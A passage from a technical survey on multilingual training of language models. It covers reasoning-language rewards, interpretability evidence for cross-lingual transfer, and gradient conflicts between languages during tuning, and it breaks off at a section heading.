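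The run on all eleven languages used the same number of prompts as the others, so only about one in eleven was in Swahili. It raised the Swahili score by 20.7 points, barely more than training with no Swahili. For languages that benefit less from training in other languages, a small share of the prompts helped much less than a full set.

Much of the extra gain from training in Swahili may have been specific to the training puzzles, however. On the 30 kinds of puzzle new to the models, Swahili training raised Swahili scores by 7.4 points and Bengali training raised them by 6.6. The training puzzles came from templates, so a model could learn their Swahili wording without learning much that carries over to other puzzles.

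The new puzzles also test the German result. In these runs the models reasoned mostly in English whatever the prompt's language, so German training could no longer help by teaching them to switch to English. German and English training data gave gains within 0.4 points of each other in every test language except English, where English data was ahead by 0.9 points.

On easy maths problems, the gains depended mostly on how well the model did before this training. The 4B base model gained 61.0 points in its training language and reached 77.9%. The post-trained version, which was already good at these problems, gained 1.0 point and reached 81.9%. For a base model, this stage appears to provide much of the improvement that ordinary post-training would have given. The 4B base model also showed the same contrast between Bengali and Swahili that Huang and colleagues found. Training on English puzzles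 raised its easy-maths score by 68.0 points in Bengali and by 21.5 in Swahili.

### The price of reasoning in the user's language

Dobler and colleagues compared their two reasoning rewards in cases where both had led the model to use the rewarded language. English reasoning scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model. The advantage was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German. Speakers of languages with less data therefore give up more performance to get reasoning they can read.

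These costs are still much lower than in the earlier experiments. Park and colleagues' reward for Ukrainian words cost 8.4 points. When Huang and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the language of the question, the German-trained model's average on MMath500 fell from 61.4% to 52.0%. Part of the difference may come from how each study combined the two goals. The table shows what four kinds of answer would earn, leaving out the bonus for format and assuming that each language score runs from 0 to 1:

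| Answer | Park and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Dobler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, in the user's language | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Right, in English | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, in the user's language | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, in English | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues' reward gives a wrong answer in German the same score as a right one in English, so it does not favour the right one. Dobler and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the language bonus only to correct answers. The studies also differ in their models and tests, so the reward design is only one possible cause of any difference in their results.

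The GRPO formula can cancel Park and colleagues' bonus. In the example with one correct English attempt, the bonus changes the four rewards from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula then subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the same advantages as before, so the group still pushes the model towards English just as strongly. The bonus makes a difference only in other groups, for example when a Ukrainian attempt is also right and earns more than the English one.

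A language reward also needs a way to recognise the language. Park and colleagues counted words by script. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) describes a similar check, which withholds the language reward from text that mixes scripts. The paper combines the language reward with a reward for matching the meaning of a reference answer. Checking the script works for Thai but can't distinguish Swahili from English, because both use the Latin alphabet, so Swahili needs a language-detection program instead.

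Prompting a model to reason in the user's language can also reduce its accuracy. *LANG* (2026) reports that one prompting method raised the consistency of Qwen 2.5 3B's reasoning language from 23.3% to 85.1% but lowered accuracy by 11.3%. The paper proposes giving the model hints during training, and reports better accuracy with almost perfect consistency.

The trade-off may nearly disappear if the model can already reason well in the language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos first tuned models on about 59,000 worked examples of reasoning in Greek. The original models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 trials, even when the question was in Greek. On a Greek test, the best of fifteen tuned versions scored 76.5%, against 77.2% for the original model reasoning in another language. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness, 98.2% of the reasoning was still in the right language. We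 would expect this from the arithmetic of GRPO, because English attempts were rare and had little advantage in accuracy. But few languages have 59,000 worked examples, and the Greek ones came from commercial models that already wrote good Greek.

### Losses on hard mathematics

Dobler and colleagues also found serious losses, mostly in the post-trained Qwen3 models. These models had already learned to solve difficult maths problems, and the new training on puzzles damaged that ability. The 4B model lost 15.7 points on hard maths in the language of its training data and 20.7 points in other languages. The base models, which had little of this ability to begin with, gained between 6 and 17 points.

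The size of the loss depended heavily on the training language. The table shows the change in hard-maths accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over 18 test languages:

| Training language | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.4 | −4.2 | −3.9 |
| Spanish | −7.2 | −19.2 | −8.6 |
| Thai | −20.8 | −24.7 | −10.4 |
| Bengali | −22.2 | −22.7 | −21.9 |
| Telugu | −23.0 | −18.5 | −28.5 |
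| Swahili | −16.2 | −25.5 | −25.7 |
| All eleven | −12.8 | −22.4 | −8.9 |

English prompts largely protected the models, even though every run in the table rewarded reasoning in English. The eleven-language mixture, in which about 9% of prompts were in English, protected them much less.

The 4B model trained on Swahili shows how mixed the results can be for a single language. In Swahili, it gained 22.0 points on the training puzzles and 2.2 on easy maths, but lost 14.8 on hard maths. In English, it lost 37.8 points on hard maths and 19.2 on tasks such as sorting words or spelling them backwards, though it gained 6.6 on the Swahili version of those tasks. Training on Telugu caused a similar loss on the English version, but training on the other languages or the mixture of all eleven did not. Testing this model only on Swahili puzzles would have missed all of its losses.

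Rewarding reasoning in the user's language sometimes hurt performance when rewarding reasoning in English did not. Gemma 3 1B trained on Swahili and Gemma 3 4B trained on Bengali both got worse at easy maths with the native-language reward and better with the English one. But the 1B model did not have this problem with Bengali, nor did the 4B model with Swahili, so a developer could not have predicted the failures from the language alone.

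Dobler and colleagues left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, as many recent recipes do. They acknowledge that the penalty might have reduced the losses but could also have limited the gains. They also used the same settings for every model and language, so more careful tuning might have avoided some of the losses.

Each configuration ran only once, with a single random seed. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one supervised Greek run three times and changed only the seed, the scores ranged from 68.7% to 76.4%. If reinforcement learning varies as much, the difference between, for example, Telugu and Swahili training for one model could be due to chance. The broader pattern, that training on English did the least damage, is much less likely to be due to chance because it held in all three Qwen3 models.

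## What changes inside the model

After training on English puzzles, Qwen3 became much better at Bengali maths, although the training included no Bengali. Test scores can't show how an improvement gets from one language to another, so some researchers study what happens between a model's input and its output. Four explanations are common, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | How tuning in one language helps another | Prediction |
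|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Tuning teaches the task format, which lets the model use what it learned in pretraining | A few examples bring large gains, but languages that pretraining barely covered gain little |
| Stray data | The tuning data contains some text in the other language | Gains follow the languages in the data and disappear if developers filter them out |
| Shared representations | Languages share internal machinery, so a skill improved in one is available in others | Languages missing from the data gain too, but distant ones gain less |
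| Output control | The model gets better at replying in the right language | Scores rise only where the model used to reply in the wrong language |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Even if English tuning elicits existing ability in Bengali, something must connect the two, and shared representations are the obvious candidate.

Only comparing the same model before and after tuning can show directly what tuning changed. The best-known studies of multilingual models examined each model at a single point in training, so they are evidence about what tuning starts from.

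### Methods for looking inside

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer adjusts. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with every token in its vocabulary to work out which one is likely to come next. A method known as the logit lens carries out this final step early, on the vector from a middle layer:

$$p_i = \text{softmax}\left(W\,\text{norm}(h_i)\right)$$

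Here $h_i$ is the vector after layer $i$, and norm rescales it. $W$ is the model's output matrix, with one row per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If the lens gives "flower" at layer 50 and the model then outputs the Chinese word for flower, the vector was closer to English partway through. The lens does not detect anything in the vector that doesn't resemble a vocabulary token.

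Researchers also look for language neurons, which are single units within a layer that are active mostly on tokens from one language. If they find some for Swahili, they can disable them and test whether the model gets worse at Swahili while its French stays the same.

Other experiments change the vectors while the model is running. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the prompt so that the model gets a fact wrong, then restore the original vector at one layer. If the right answer returns, that layer carried the fact. Steering changes a vector $h$ to $h + \gamma v$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength. For example, subtracting the vector for "hate" from the vector for "love" gives a $v$ that pushes the output towards love. These interventions give stronger evidence than the logit lens, because information that the lens shows in a middle layer may have no effect on the output.

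### English in the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose pretraining text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and had to translate a fifth. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the lens produced nothing recognisable from the first 40 of the 80 layers. The English word was the most likely candidate in layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word became the most likely only in the last ten.

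Most of each middle-layer vector pointed in directions that have little to do with the next word, so Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts rather than translating into English first. They suggest that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because English dominated the model's training.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a stronger role for English. They had four newer models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and counted how often a word's English equivalent appeared in an earlier layer. This happened for 55% of words in Llama 3.1 70B and 68% in Mixtral 8x22B. In Mandarin, the share ranged from 41% in Aya 23 35B, which Cohere trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma 2 27B. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Aya and Llama small grammatical words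 mostly did not.

Schut and colleagues used steering to push the models towards 72 topic words, such as "animal". Vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than vectors made from sentences in the output language, even when the output was French or Mandarin. This suggests that the middle layers don't treat all languages equally, though the languages still share a good deal. When the researchers mixed the Dutch and English vectors for "the capital of Canada", the models still named the city about as accurately as before, but they tended to answer in English.

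Both accounts would explain why tuning in English affects other languages, and perhaps why reasoning drifts into English during reinforcement learning. However, neither study compared a model before and after tuning or included a low-resource language.

### Shared representations before any tuning

If tuning created the shared representations, a model that has only been pretrained shouldn't have them. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model from scratch and saved 200 versions during training. Half of its text was English, and the rest was split equally among eight other languages, including Indonesian and Japanese. They did not deliberately add translated text, although web data always contains a little.

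Early in training, the model mostly copied words from the prompt when asked to translate single words, given five examples in the prompt. After about 11 billion tokens, it began to translate words that look nothing alike in the two languages.

The model's middle layers developed most of what they needed for translation well before the whole model reached its final accuracy. Körner and colleagues combined the final model's lower and upper layers with middle layers from earlier versions. With middle layers from the version at 18.8 billion tokens, the combined model reached 90% of the final model's accuracy. The final model was still a weak translator, with an accuracy of only 32.1%.

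Instruction tuning and preference optimisation can therefore start from representations that languages already share. This is less clear for the languages with the least data. After 18.8 billion training tokens, the model had read about 1.2 billion in each language other than English, whereas the 36 languages in Chen and Jumelet's lowest tier have at most 10 million tokens each in Common Crawl.

Some of the similarity may not require training on several languages together. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that models trained separately on single languages arrange their vectors similarly enough that a simple rotation maps one model's vectors onto another's. But *Double Trouble* (2026) cautions that a high similarity score does not prove that two models represent a language in the same way.

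### Reading comprehension before and after tuning

*Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their post-trained versions on XQuAD, a reading test in 12 languages. In the main task, the passage and answer were in English, but the question was in another language, such as Arabic or Vietnamese. Each prompt included two solved examples. The table shows F1 scores before and after post-training. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100. The last column shows how many of the wrong answers in the main task were in the wrong language.

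| Model | All in English | Only the question in another language | All in another language | Wrong answers in the wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 → 77.9 | 49.0 → 72.1 | 70.3 → 65.0 | 0.3% → 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4 → 83.3 | 58.7 → 73.1 | 74.7 → 74.1 | 60.2% → 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 → 83.7 | 66.8 → 78.7 | 72.9 → 75.5 | 1.9% → 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.4 → 81.8 | 57.5 → 76.4 | 66.1 → 71.6 | 1.0% → 0.7% |
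| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 79.6 → 62.0 | 58.7 → 56.6 | 64.9 → 49.4 | 21.2% → 2.8% |

Better control over the output language probably explains much of the improvement in the 70B version of Llama, since most of its wrong answers had been in the wrong language and post-training almost eliminated these. It can't explain the 8B version's 23-point gain, because that model had hardly ever answered in the wrong language.

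Elicitation is a better explanation for the 8B version. Gao and colleagues removed parts of the passage to find out which sentence most influenced the first word of the answer. In the base model, this was the sentence containing the answer 67.6% of the time for questions in other languages and 66.6% for English questions. The base model was therefore about as good at finding the right sentence for an Arabic question as for an English one, but much worse at answering the Arabic one. After post-training, it found the right sentence 83.4% of the time for other languages and 89.9% for English, so tuning also improved the search.

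They also measured how similar the model's vectors were for the same question in English and in another language. In the base model, the vectors were already similar in the middle layers but diverged in the last few, even though the correct answer was the same English phrase in both cases. Post-training reduced this divergence, most of all for languages written in the Latin alphabet. Tuning thus seems to have acted mainly on the steps that turn an internal answer into words. The last layers also help determine word endings, so changing them might disturb grammar the model has learned only weakly, though nobody has tested this.

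To check that post-training was responsible, Gao and colleagues tuned the 8B base model themselves on Tülu 3, a public instruction dataset. This raised the score for questions in other languages to 70.8, close to that of Meta's version. But Tülu 3 contains several languages, so the experiment can't separate elicitation from the effect of examples in those languages.

Tuning Llama 8B would not have helped a Vietnamese speaker asking about a Vietnamese text, as the "all in another language" column shows. The true loss may be smaller than the measured five points, because post-trained models tend to include unnecessary words in their answers, which lowers F1. Still, the large gain occurred only when the question was in another language and the passage was in English.

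### Neurons that several languages use

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, looked for changes in individual neurons. They took two 7-billion-parameter maths models already instruction-tuned in ten languages and applied She and colleagues' method, which uses DPO to favour solutions that a translation program can match with the English solution.

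For each neuron, they recorded $p_k$, how often it was active when the model processed solutions in language $k$. They then looked for neurons with a low score on

$$-\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k \;-\; \lambda \max_k p_k$$

where $p'_k$ is $p_k$ divided by the sum over all languages, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is the entropy, which is zero if a neuron is active in only one language and about 2.3 if it is equally active in all ten. The second term favours neurons that are active often. The researchers kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and counted the languages in which each was highly active. They called a neuron language-specific if the count was one, and language-related if it was two to nine.

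Disabling a language's neurons before the DPO stage mainly reduced accuracy in that language. Disabling English's neurons hardly changed its accuracy, perhaps because English relies on neurons that all ten languages use. An answer counted as correct only if it was also in the right language, so a drop in Swahili accuracy could mean that the model could no longer solve the problems or just that it had stopped answering in Swahili.

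In one run, DPO covered only Chinese and German, and in another only Swahili and Thai. The table shows accuracy on MGSM:

| Test language | Before DPO | DPO in Chinese and German | DPO in Swahili and Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 59.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| German | 61.2% | 66.8% | 69.2% |
| Swahili | 50.4% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Thai | 53.2% | 55.6% | 58.8% |
| Bengali | 43.6% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
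| French | 56.8% | 69.2% | 70.4% |
| English | 75.6% | 75.2% | 77.6% |

The language of the preference data made surprisingly little difference. The model did equally well in Swahili with and without Swahili data, and it did better in Chinese and German after training on Swahili and Thai than after training on Chinese and German. This counts against the stray-data explanation, at least for a model that has already been trained on maths in all these languages.

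After DPO in Chinese and German, those two languages had on average 37 fewer language-specific neurons and 232 more language-related ones. The other languages, which got no DPO data, changed almost as much, with 36 fewer and 205 more. This is what we would expect if training shifted processing to neurons that several languages share.

The changes were small, though. Before DPO, a language other than English had on average 613 language-specific neurons and 2,006 language-related ones. About 92% of the language-related neurons stayed the same after training, no more change than the researchers saw when they switched to a different set of maths problems. They also didn't test whether the newly shared neurons caused the gains. One could test this by disabling only those neurons in the trained model and checking whether the Swahili improvement disappears.

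### Distance from English

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, provide a more direct test of shared representations. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems in one language at a time, either updating all the layers or freezing the first 12 (along with the token embeddings and the output matrix). These are the MGSM results for English training, without solved examples in the prompt:

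| Test language | Before tuning | All layers tuned | First 12 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.6% | 43.2% | 46.8% |
| German | 16.0% | 37.2% | 35.2% |
| Russian | 14.0% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
| Chinese | 8.8% | 24.4% | 26.4% |
| Thai | 12.0% | 14.4% | 24.0% |
| Swahili | 7.2% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| Bengali | 11.6% | 6.4% | 20.4% |
| Telugu | 0.0% | 2.4% | 16.4% |

Ordinary tuning on English problems more than doubled accuracy in German. Because the problems were in English, stray German text is very unlikely to be the cause. Ryan and colleagues may be right that stray text helped Tülu, but other languages can improve without it.

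The amount of pretraining text fits the results for Swahili, Bengali and Telugu better than distance from English does. Bengali is distantly related to English and lost 5.2 points, while Chinese is unrelated and gained 15.6. We would expect pretraining text to matter if tuning elicits abilities the model already has. We would also expect it if tuning works through representations shared across languages, since a model needs enough text in a language to include it in them.

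Freezing the early layers helped most in the languages that had gained least from ordinary tuning. Telugu went from nothing to 16.4% without any Telugu training data, so ordinary tuning must have failed to bring out some existing ability to solve Telugu problems. A small gain after English tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks competence in a language, which complicates the usual test for elicitation. That test takes a large gain from a few hundred examples as a sign of hidden competence and a small gain as a sign of none.

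Wilie and colleagues traced the difference to how well languages mix inside the model. They gave it sentences with the same meanings in 31 languages and found each sentence's ten nearest neighbours among the vectors at each layer. $B$ is the share of a language's sentences whose neighbours come from at least five other languages. $R$ is the share of the other languages that appear among its neighbours at all. The score for a language combines them:

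$$\text{ILO} = \frac{2BR}{B+R}$$

If 60% of a language's sentences have such mixed neighbours and 90% of the other languages appear among those neighbours, the score is 0.72. Ordinary tuning lowered the average score from about the fourth layer onwards. Freezing the first 12 layers kept it close to its original level.

This experiment is the best evidence here that shared representations matter for transfer, because it changed which layers could learn. But freezing layers also limits how much a model can change overall, and even English improved slightly, so some of the benefit may come from that limit. A run that froze 12 later layers instead would help to separate these effects.

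The amount of sharing can also depend on the subject. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) compared a base model with three versions trained to bring its languages closer together. In the middle layers, the languages merged on general-knowledge questions but stayed largely separate on questions about local culture, and performance on the cultural questions fell. Larger models may also share less. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) hypothesises that they work more in separate spaces for each language, which would limit transfer.

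### The step into the target language

A model can work out an answer and still fail to express it in the user's language. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, tested how common this is by asking Aya 23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. With the logit lens, they checked whether the right concept appeared in a middle layer in any language other than the source. The share of failures due to the final step is

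$$\frac{\text{words right in a middle layer} - \text{words right in the output}}{\text{words wrong in the output}}$$

If a model gets 300 of 400 words right in a middle layer but only 120 right in the output, the final step accounts for 180 of the 280 failures, or 64%. The final step accounted for more than half of the failures in 65% of the language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. When Llama translated from Spanish into Marathi, the final step accounted for 91.1% of the failures.

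The measure probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it counts a word as right in the middle layers if the correct concept appears in any of several layers and any of dozens of languages, but it gives the output only one chance to be right. The model can also fail to understand the input. When Aya translated from Spanish, the right concept appeared in a middle layer for 84.6% of words on average, but when it translated from Telugu, the figure was only 25.3%, so Aya often failed to understand the Telugu word. Someone who asks questions and reads answers in Telugu would face problems with both understanding and output.

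It is also unclear what tuning could do about a failure at the final step. If Llama represents the concept of a cat but doesn't write the Marathi word, it may be choosing the wrong language, or it may never have learned the word. Output control can fix only the first problem. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports that editing certain neurons in the late layers reduces unwanted language switches without harming general ability. To teach missing vocabulary, a developer would need more text in the language. Kew and colleagues' Llama 2 models replied in Icelandic but wrote mostly nonsense because they hadn't learned enough vocabulary or grammar.

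Bafna and colleagues studied only finished models, so their results do not show whether post-training raised or lowered the barrier between finding a concept and writing the word for it. In four language pairs, the 70B version of Llama found about as many concepts in its middle layers as the 8B version but wrote more of the words correctly, so scale seems to help with the final step.

### Rewarding agreement between languages

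If good answers in different languages have similar representations in the middle layers, that similarity could serve as a reward. Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2026) tried this in *LaCoMSA* with a version of Llama 3 8B already trained with DPO in English. For each Spanish prompt, for example, the model wrote ten answers in Spanish and ten to the English version of the prompt. A Spanish answer's basic score, $m$, was the average similarity between its middle-layer vector and those of the English answers.

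This score has an obvious flaw, since an English reply to a Spanish prompt would resemble the English answers very closely. The researchers therefore added a weight based on the last layer, where languages separate:

$$r = m \cdot \sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\phi - m)\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the answer's last-layer similarity to typical Spanish text minus its similarity to typical English text, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from DPO. Suppose an English answer has $m = 0.9$ and $\phi = -0.2$, and a Spanish answer has $m = 0.8$ and $\phi = 0.2$. The English answer has the higher $m$, but with the weight it scores 0.33 and the Spanish answer scores 0.34. DPO then trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

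Training covered English, French, German, Russian and Spanish. The table shows averages over all five before training and after two rounds:

| Measure | Before | Similarity only | With the language weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length | 12.3% | 6.4% | 19.1% |
| Replies in the right language | 80.6% | 20.5% | 90.8% |
| MT-Bench rating by GPT-4o, out of 10 | 6.20 | 6.99 | 7.19 |

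When similarity was the only reward, the share of Spanish prompts that got a Spanish reply fell from 75.2% to 0.6%. The model's content was consistent across languages, but training on that consistency alone taught it to write in English. GPT-4o still gave these models higher ratings on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, although fewer than half of the replies were in the right language. Ratings from a judge that overlooks the language of a reply can therefore hide a model's failure to answer in the right language.

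Better control over the output language doesn't explain the whole gain from the full method. Nearly all replies to English prompts were already in English, yet the win rate on those prompts rose from 17.2% to 22.8%. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed, apart from a rise of about 1.6 points on translated MMLU, so the improvement was mostly in the judged quality of the answers.

Tran and colleagues also compared the model's middle layers before and after training. They measured how tightly answers to the same question clustered across two languages, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score rose from 0.35 to 0.38 for English and German, and from 0.38 to 0.42 for English and Spanish. Because the method selects answers for this kind of similarity, a small rise is unsurprising and does not show that closer representations produced the better answers.

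French and German count as "lower-resource" in this method only because they have less data than English. The reward relies on the model already representing a good answer in the target language close to a good English answer in its middle layers. If the model represents Yoruba too poorly for that, the similarity score will contain little information about which Yoruba answer is better.

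## When training on one language harms another

The shared parameters that carry a skill from German to Bengali can also carry damage. A little calculus shows when a language loses out.

### One step on a mixture of two languages

Suppose a developer trains a model on a mixture of English and Swahili, with a share $w$ of English. Each language has its own loss, $L_{\text{en}}$ or $L_{\text{sw}}$, which is high when the model does badly in that language. The gradient of a loss, written $g$, has one number for each parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training therefore moves the parameters $\theta$ a small distance in the opposite direction to the mixture's gradient:

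$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\left(w\,g_{\text{en}} + (1-w)\,g_{\text{sw}}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the change in the Swahili loss is roughly the inner product of the Swahili gradient and the step (multiply the matching entries and add up the results):

$$\Delta L_{\text{sw}} \approx g_{\text{sw}}\cdot\Delta\theta = -\eta\left(w\,g_{\text{sw}}\cdot g_{\text{en}} + (1-w)\,\lVert g_{\text{sw}}\rVert^2\right)$$

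The Swahili loss falls only if the bracket is positive, meaning that the Swahili gradient has a positive inner product with the mixture's gradient. The second term is never negative, because a small step on Swahili data helps Swahili. The first term is negative if the two gradients conflict.

Suppose that both gradients have length 1 and that the cosine of the angle between them is −0.6. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and −1 means opposite directions.) The bracket is then $-0.6w + (1-w) = 1 - 1.6w$, so Swahili improves only if English makes up less than 62.5% of the mixture. The table shows the change in each loss as a multiple of $\eta$, with negative numbers for improvement:

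| English share | Change in English loss | Change in Swahili loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.12 | −0.52 |
| 50% | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 62.5% | −0.40 | 0 |
| 95% | −0.92 | +0.52 |

When the training data is 95% English and 5% Swahili, the model gets worse at Swahili with each step. That share of English is typical for instruction data, or even low. Both languages improve only if the English share is between 37.5% and 62.5%.

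In real training, gradients change as the parameters move (an effect of curvature), so the estimate becomes less accurate for larger steps. Common optimisers also rescale each parameter's step using a running record of past gradients, so the model doesn't move exactly along the current gradient. And gradients rarely have equal lengths. If the Swahili gradient were twice as long as the English one, Swahili would improve up to an English share of about 77%, and if it were half as long, up to about 45%.

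The sketch also implies that conflict is mutual, because the inner product is the same in both directions. But in pretraining experiments, Longpre and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.11) between how much one language helped another and how much it was helped in return. Only languages that shared both a family and a script tended to help each other about equally.

### Conflicts during instruction tuning

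Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, measured the cosine between different languages' gradients during tuning. Their data was 1,630 English conversations and worked reasoning problems, plus machine translations into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Indonesian, Italian, Korean and Swahili. In Llama 3 8B, the cosine often dropped below zero, meaning that the two languages' gradients conflicted. In Qwen3 8B, it was positive on average, with occasional sharp conflicts. The conflicts were concentrated in particular layers, often early or late ones.

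Hoang and colleagues then tried three ways of removing the conflicts. One, PCGrad, takes each pair of conflicting gradients and removes from one the part that points against the other. In the example above, the Swahili gradient would become $g_{\text{sw}} + 0.6\,g_{\text{en}}$, which is at right angles to the English gradient and so no longer conflicts with it. The researchers applied PCGrad separately to each small block of parameters, which saves memory and deals with conflicts in the layers where they occur.

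With two gradients of equal length, PCGrad moves the model in exactly the same direction as a mixture with half of each language. Some of its benefit could therefore come simply from giving every language an equal say. To check this, the researchers also ran ordinary tuning with balanced batches. The table shows average scores in the eight training languages:

| Base model | Test | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | Balanced batches | PCGrad |
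|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | All four tests | 38.8 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All four tests | 43.5 | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | All four tests | 63.4 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | All four tests | 68.4 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Belebele | 51.8 | 53.5 | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Belebele | 59.1 | 53.1 | 56.6 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | Belebele | 75.5 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 |
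| Qwen3 8B | Belebele | 81.8 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

Removing conflicts raised the overall average by 0.8 to 1.8 points over balanced batches. It helped with all three methods and all four models, and it raised scores by 0.9 to 2.7 points in five languages that were not in the tuning data. Conflicts therefore seem to lower scores by a real but modest amount.

Gradient conflicts between languages don't explain the largest losses, however. Llama 3 8B had more severe conflicts than Qwen3 8B, yet ordinary tuning raised its overall average by 5.2 points. Qwen3 8B lost 6.5 points on Belebele, and PCGrad recovered only 2.9 of them. Scores also fell in languages outside the tuning data, with Qwen3 4B's Belebele average across German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese dropping from 83.8 to 76.0. The tuning data may have been worse than what the models had already learned, since another model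 wrote the reasoning examples and a third translated everything into the seven other languages.

### Filtering preference pairs

Instead of altering each update, *CONGRAD* removes the preference pairs that seem to cause conflicts. The model writes four answers to each prompt and grades them itself, and the best and worst become a pair for DPO, with a penalty on length. During training, the method keeps a running average of the gradient for each language. It removes the conflicts between these averages with PCGrad and adds them up to get a consensus gradient, $c$. In the next round, each new pair $i$ gets the score

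$$s_i = \frac{g_i\cdot c}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

where $g_i$ is the pair's own gradient. This is the cosine between the two, and training uses only the highest-scoring half of the pairs in each language.

The researchers ran five rounds on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They used 100 prompts in each of ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. For comparison, they also trained on 1,000 prompts in one language at a time. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of the starting model:

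| Training pairs | Llama 3 8B, round five | Gemma 2 2B, round four |
|---|---|---|
| One language at a time | 66.1% | 39.1% |
| Ten languages, all pairs | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| Ten languages, random half | 66.3% | 54.3% |
| Ten languages, clearest difference in grades | 70.6% | 67.7% |
| Ten languages, closest to the consensus gradient | 73.2% | 69.2% |
| Ten languages, furthest from the consensus gradient | 64.3% | 54.4% |

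In a fifth round, the gradient filter's win rate with Gemma slipped to 66.4%, perhaps because of overfitting.

The gradient filter worked better than discarding pairs at random. But a filter that ignores gradients and keeps the pairs with the clearest difference in grades produced most of the gain. A small model often grades its own answers wrongly, and the gradient of a wrongly ordered pair would probably also point away from the consensus. The gradient filter may therefore work partly by removing bad labels. One could test this by applying the filter to training in a single language, where no other language can conflict.

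Joint training did not lower the average for either model, but it hurt some languages. With Llama, training on all pairs in ten languages gave lower win rates in Chinese (64.6% against 71.2%) and Arabic (64.0% against 71.3%) than single-language training did, and higher ones in Italian and Spanish. The drops may come from having less data in each language rather than from conflict between languages, since the joint run had only a tenth as many Chinese and Arabic prompts. The gradient filter raised the Chinese win rate to 74.5%, but the Arabic one only to 65.2%.

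In a separate run, the researchers added four languages with little support in Llama 3's tokeniser. They also tested the original ten-language models on three languages outside the training data. The table shows Llama's win rates:

| Language | In training? | All pairs | Clearest difference in grades | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | Yes | 69.5% | 74.3% | 76.5% |
| Lithuanian | Yes | 74.3% | 73.0% | 75.5% |
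| Slovak | Yes | 68.0% | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| Slovenian | Yes | 74.3% | 74.3% | 81.0% |
| Hindi | No | 65.0% | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| Russian | No | 66.3% | 71.3% | 71.5% |
| Vietnamese | No | 69.3% | 73.5% | 72.5% |

All of these languages did better with the gradient filter than without it. But Latvian and Slovak have far more text than Yoruba or Wolof, and the researchers acknowledge that severely low-resource languages remain an open problem. The filter improved judged quality rather than knowledge. Llama's average on a translated version of MMLU rose from 48.7% to 48.9% with the filter and to 49.5% without it.

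The filter may also discard useful cultural information. It rejected a pair of answers to a Chinese prompt about a special dinner, where the preferred answer described a family reunion with dumplings and the other a fantasy banquet with roast beef. It also rejected a pair for an English request for an ice cream slogan that relied on puns. A Chinese speaker might well want the model to learn from the first pair, even if it doesn't help in German. GPT-4o's overall win rates wouldn't necessarily reveal such a loss.

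### Forgetting in translation

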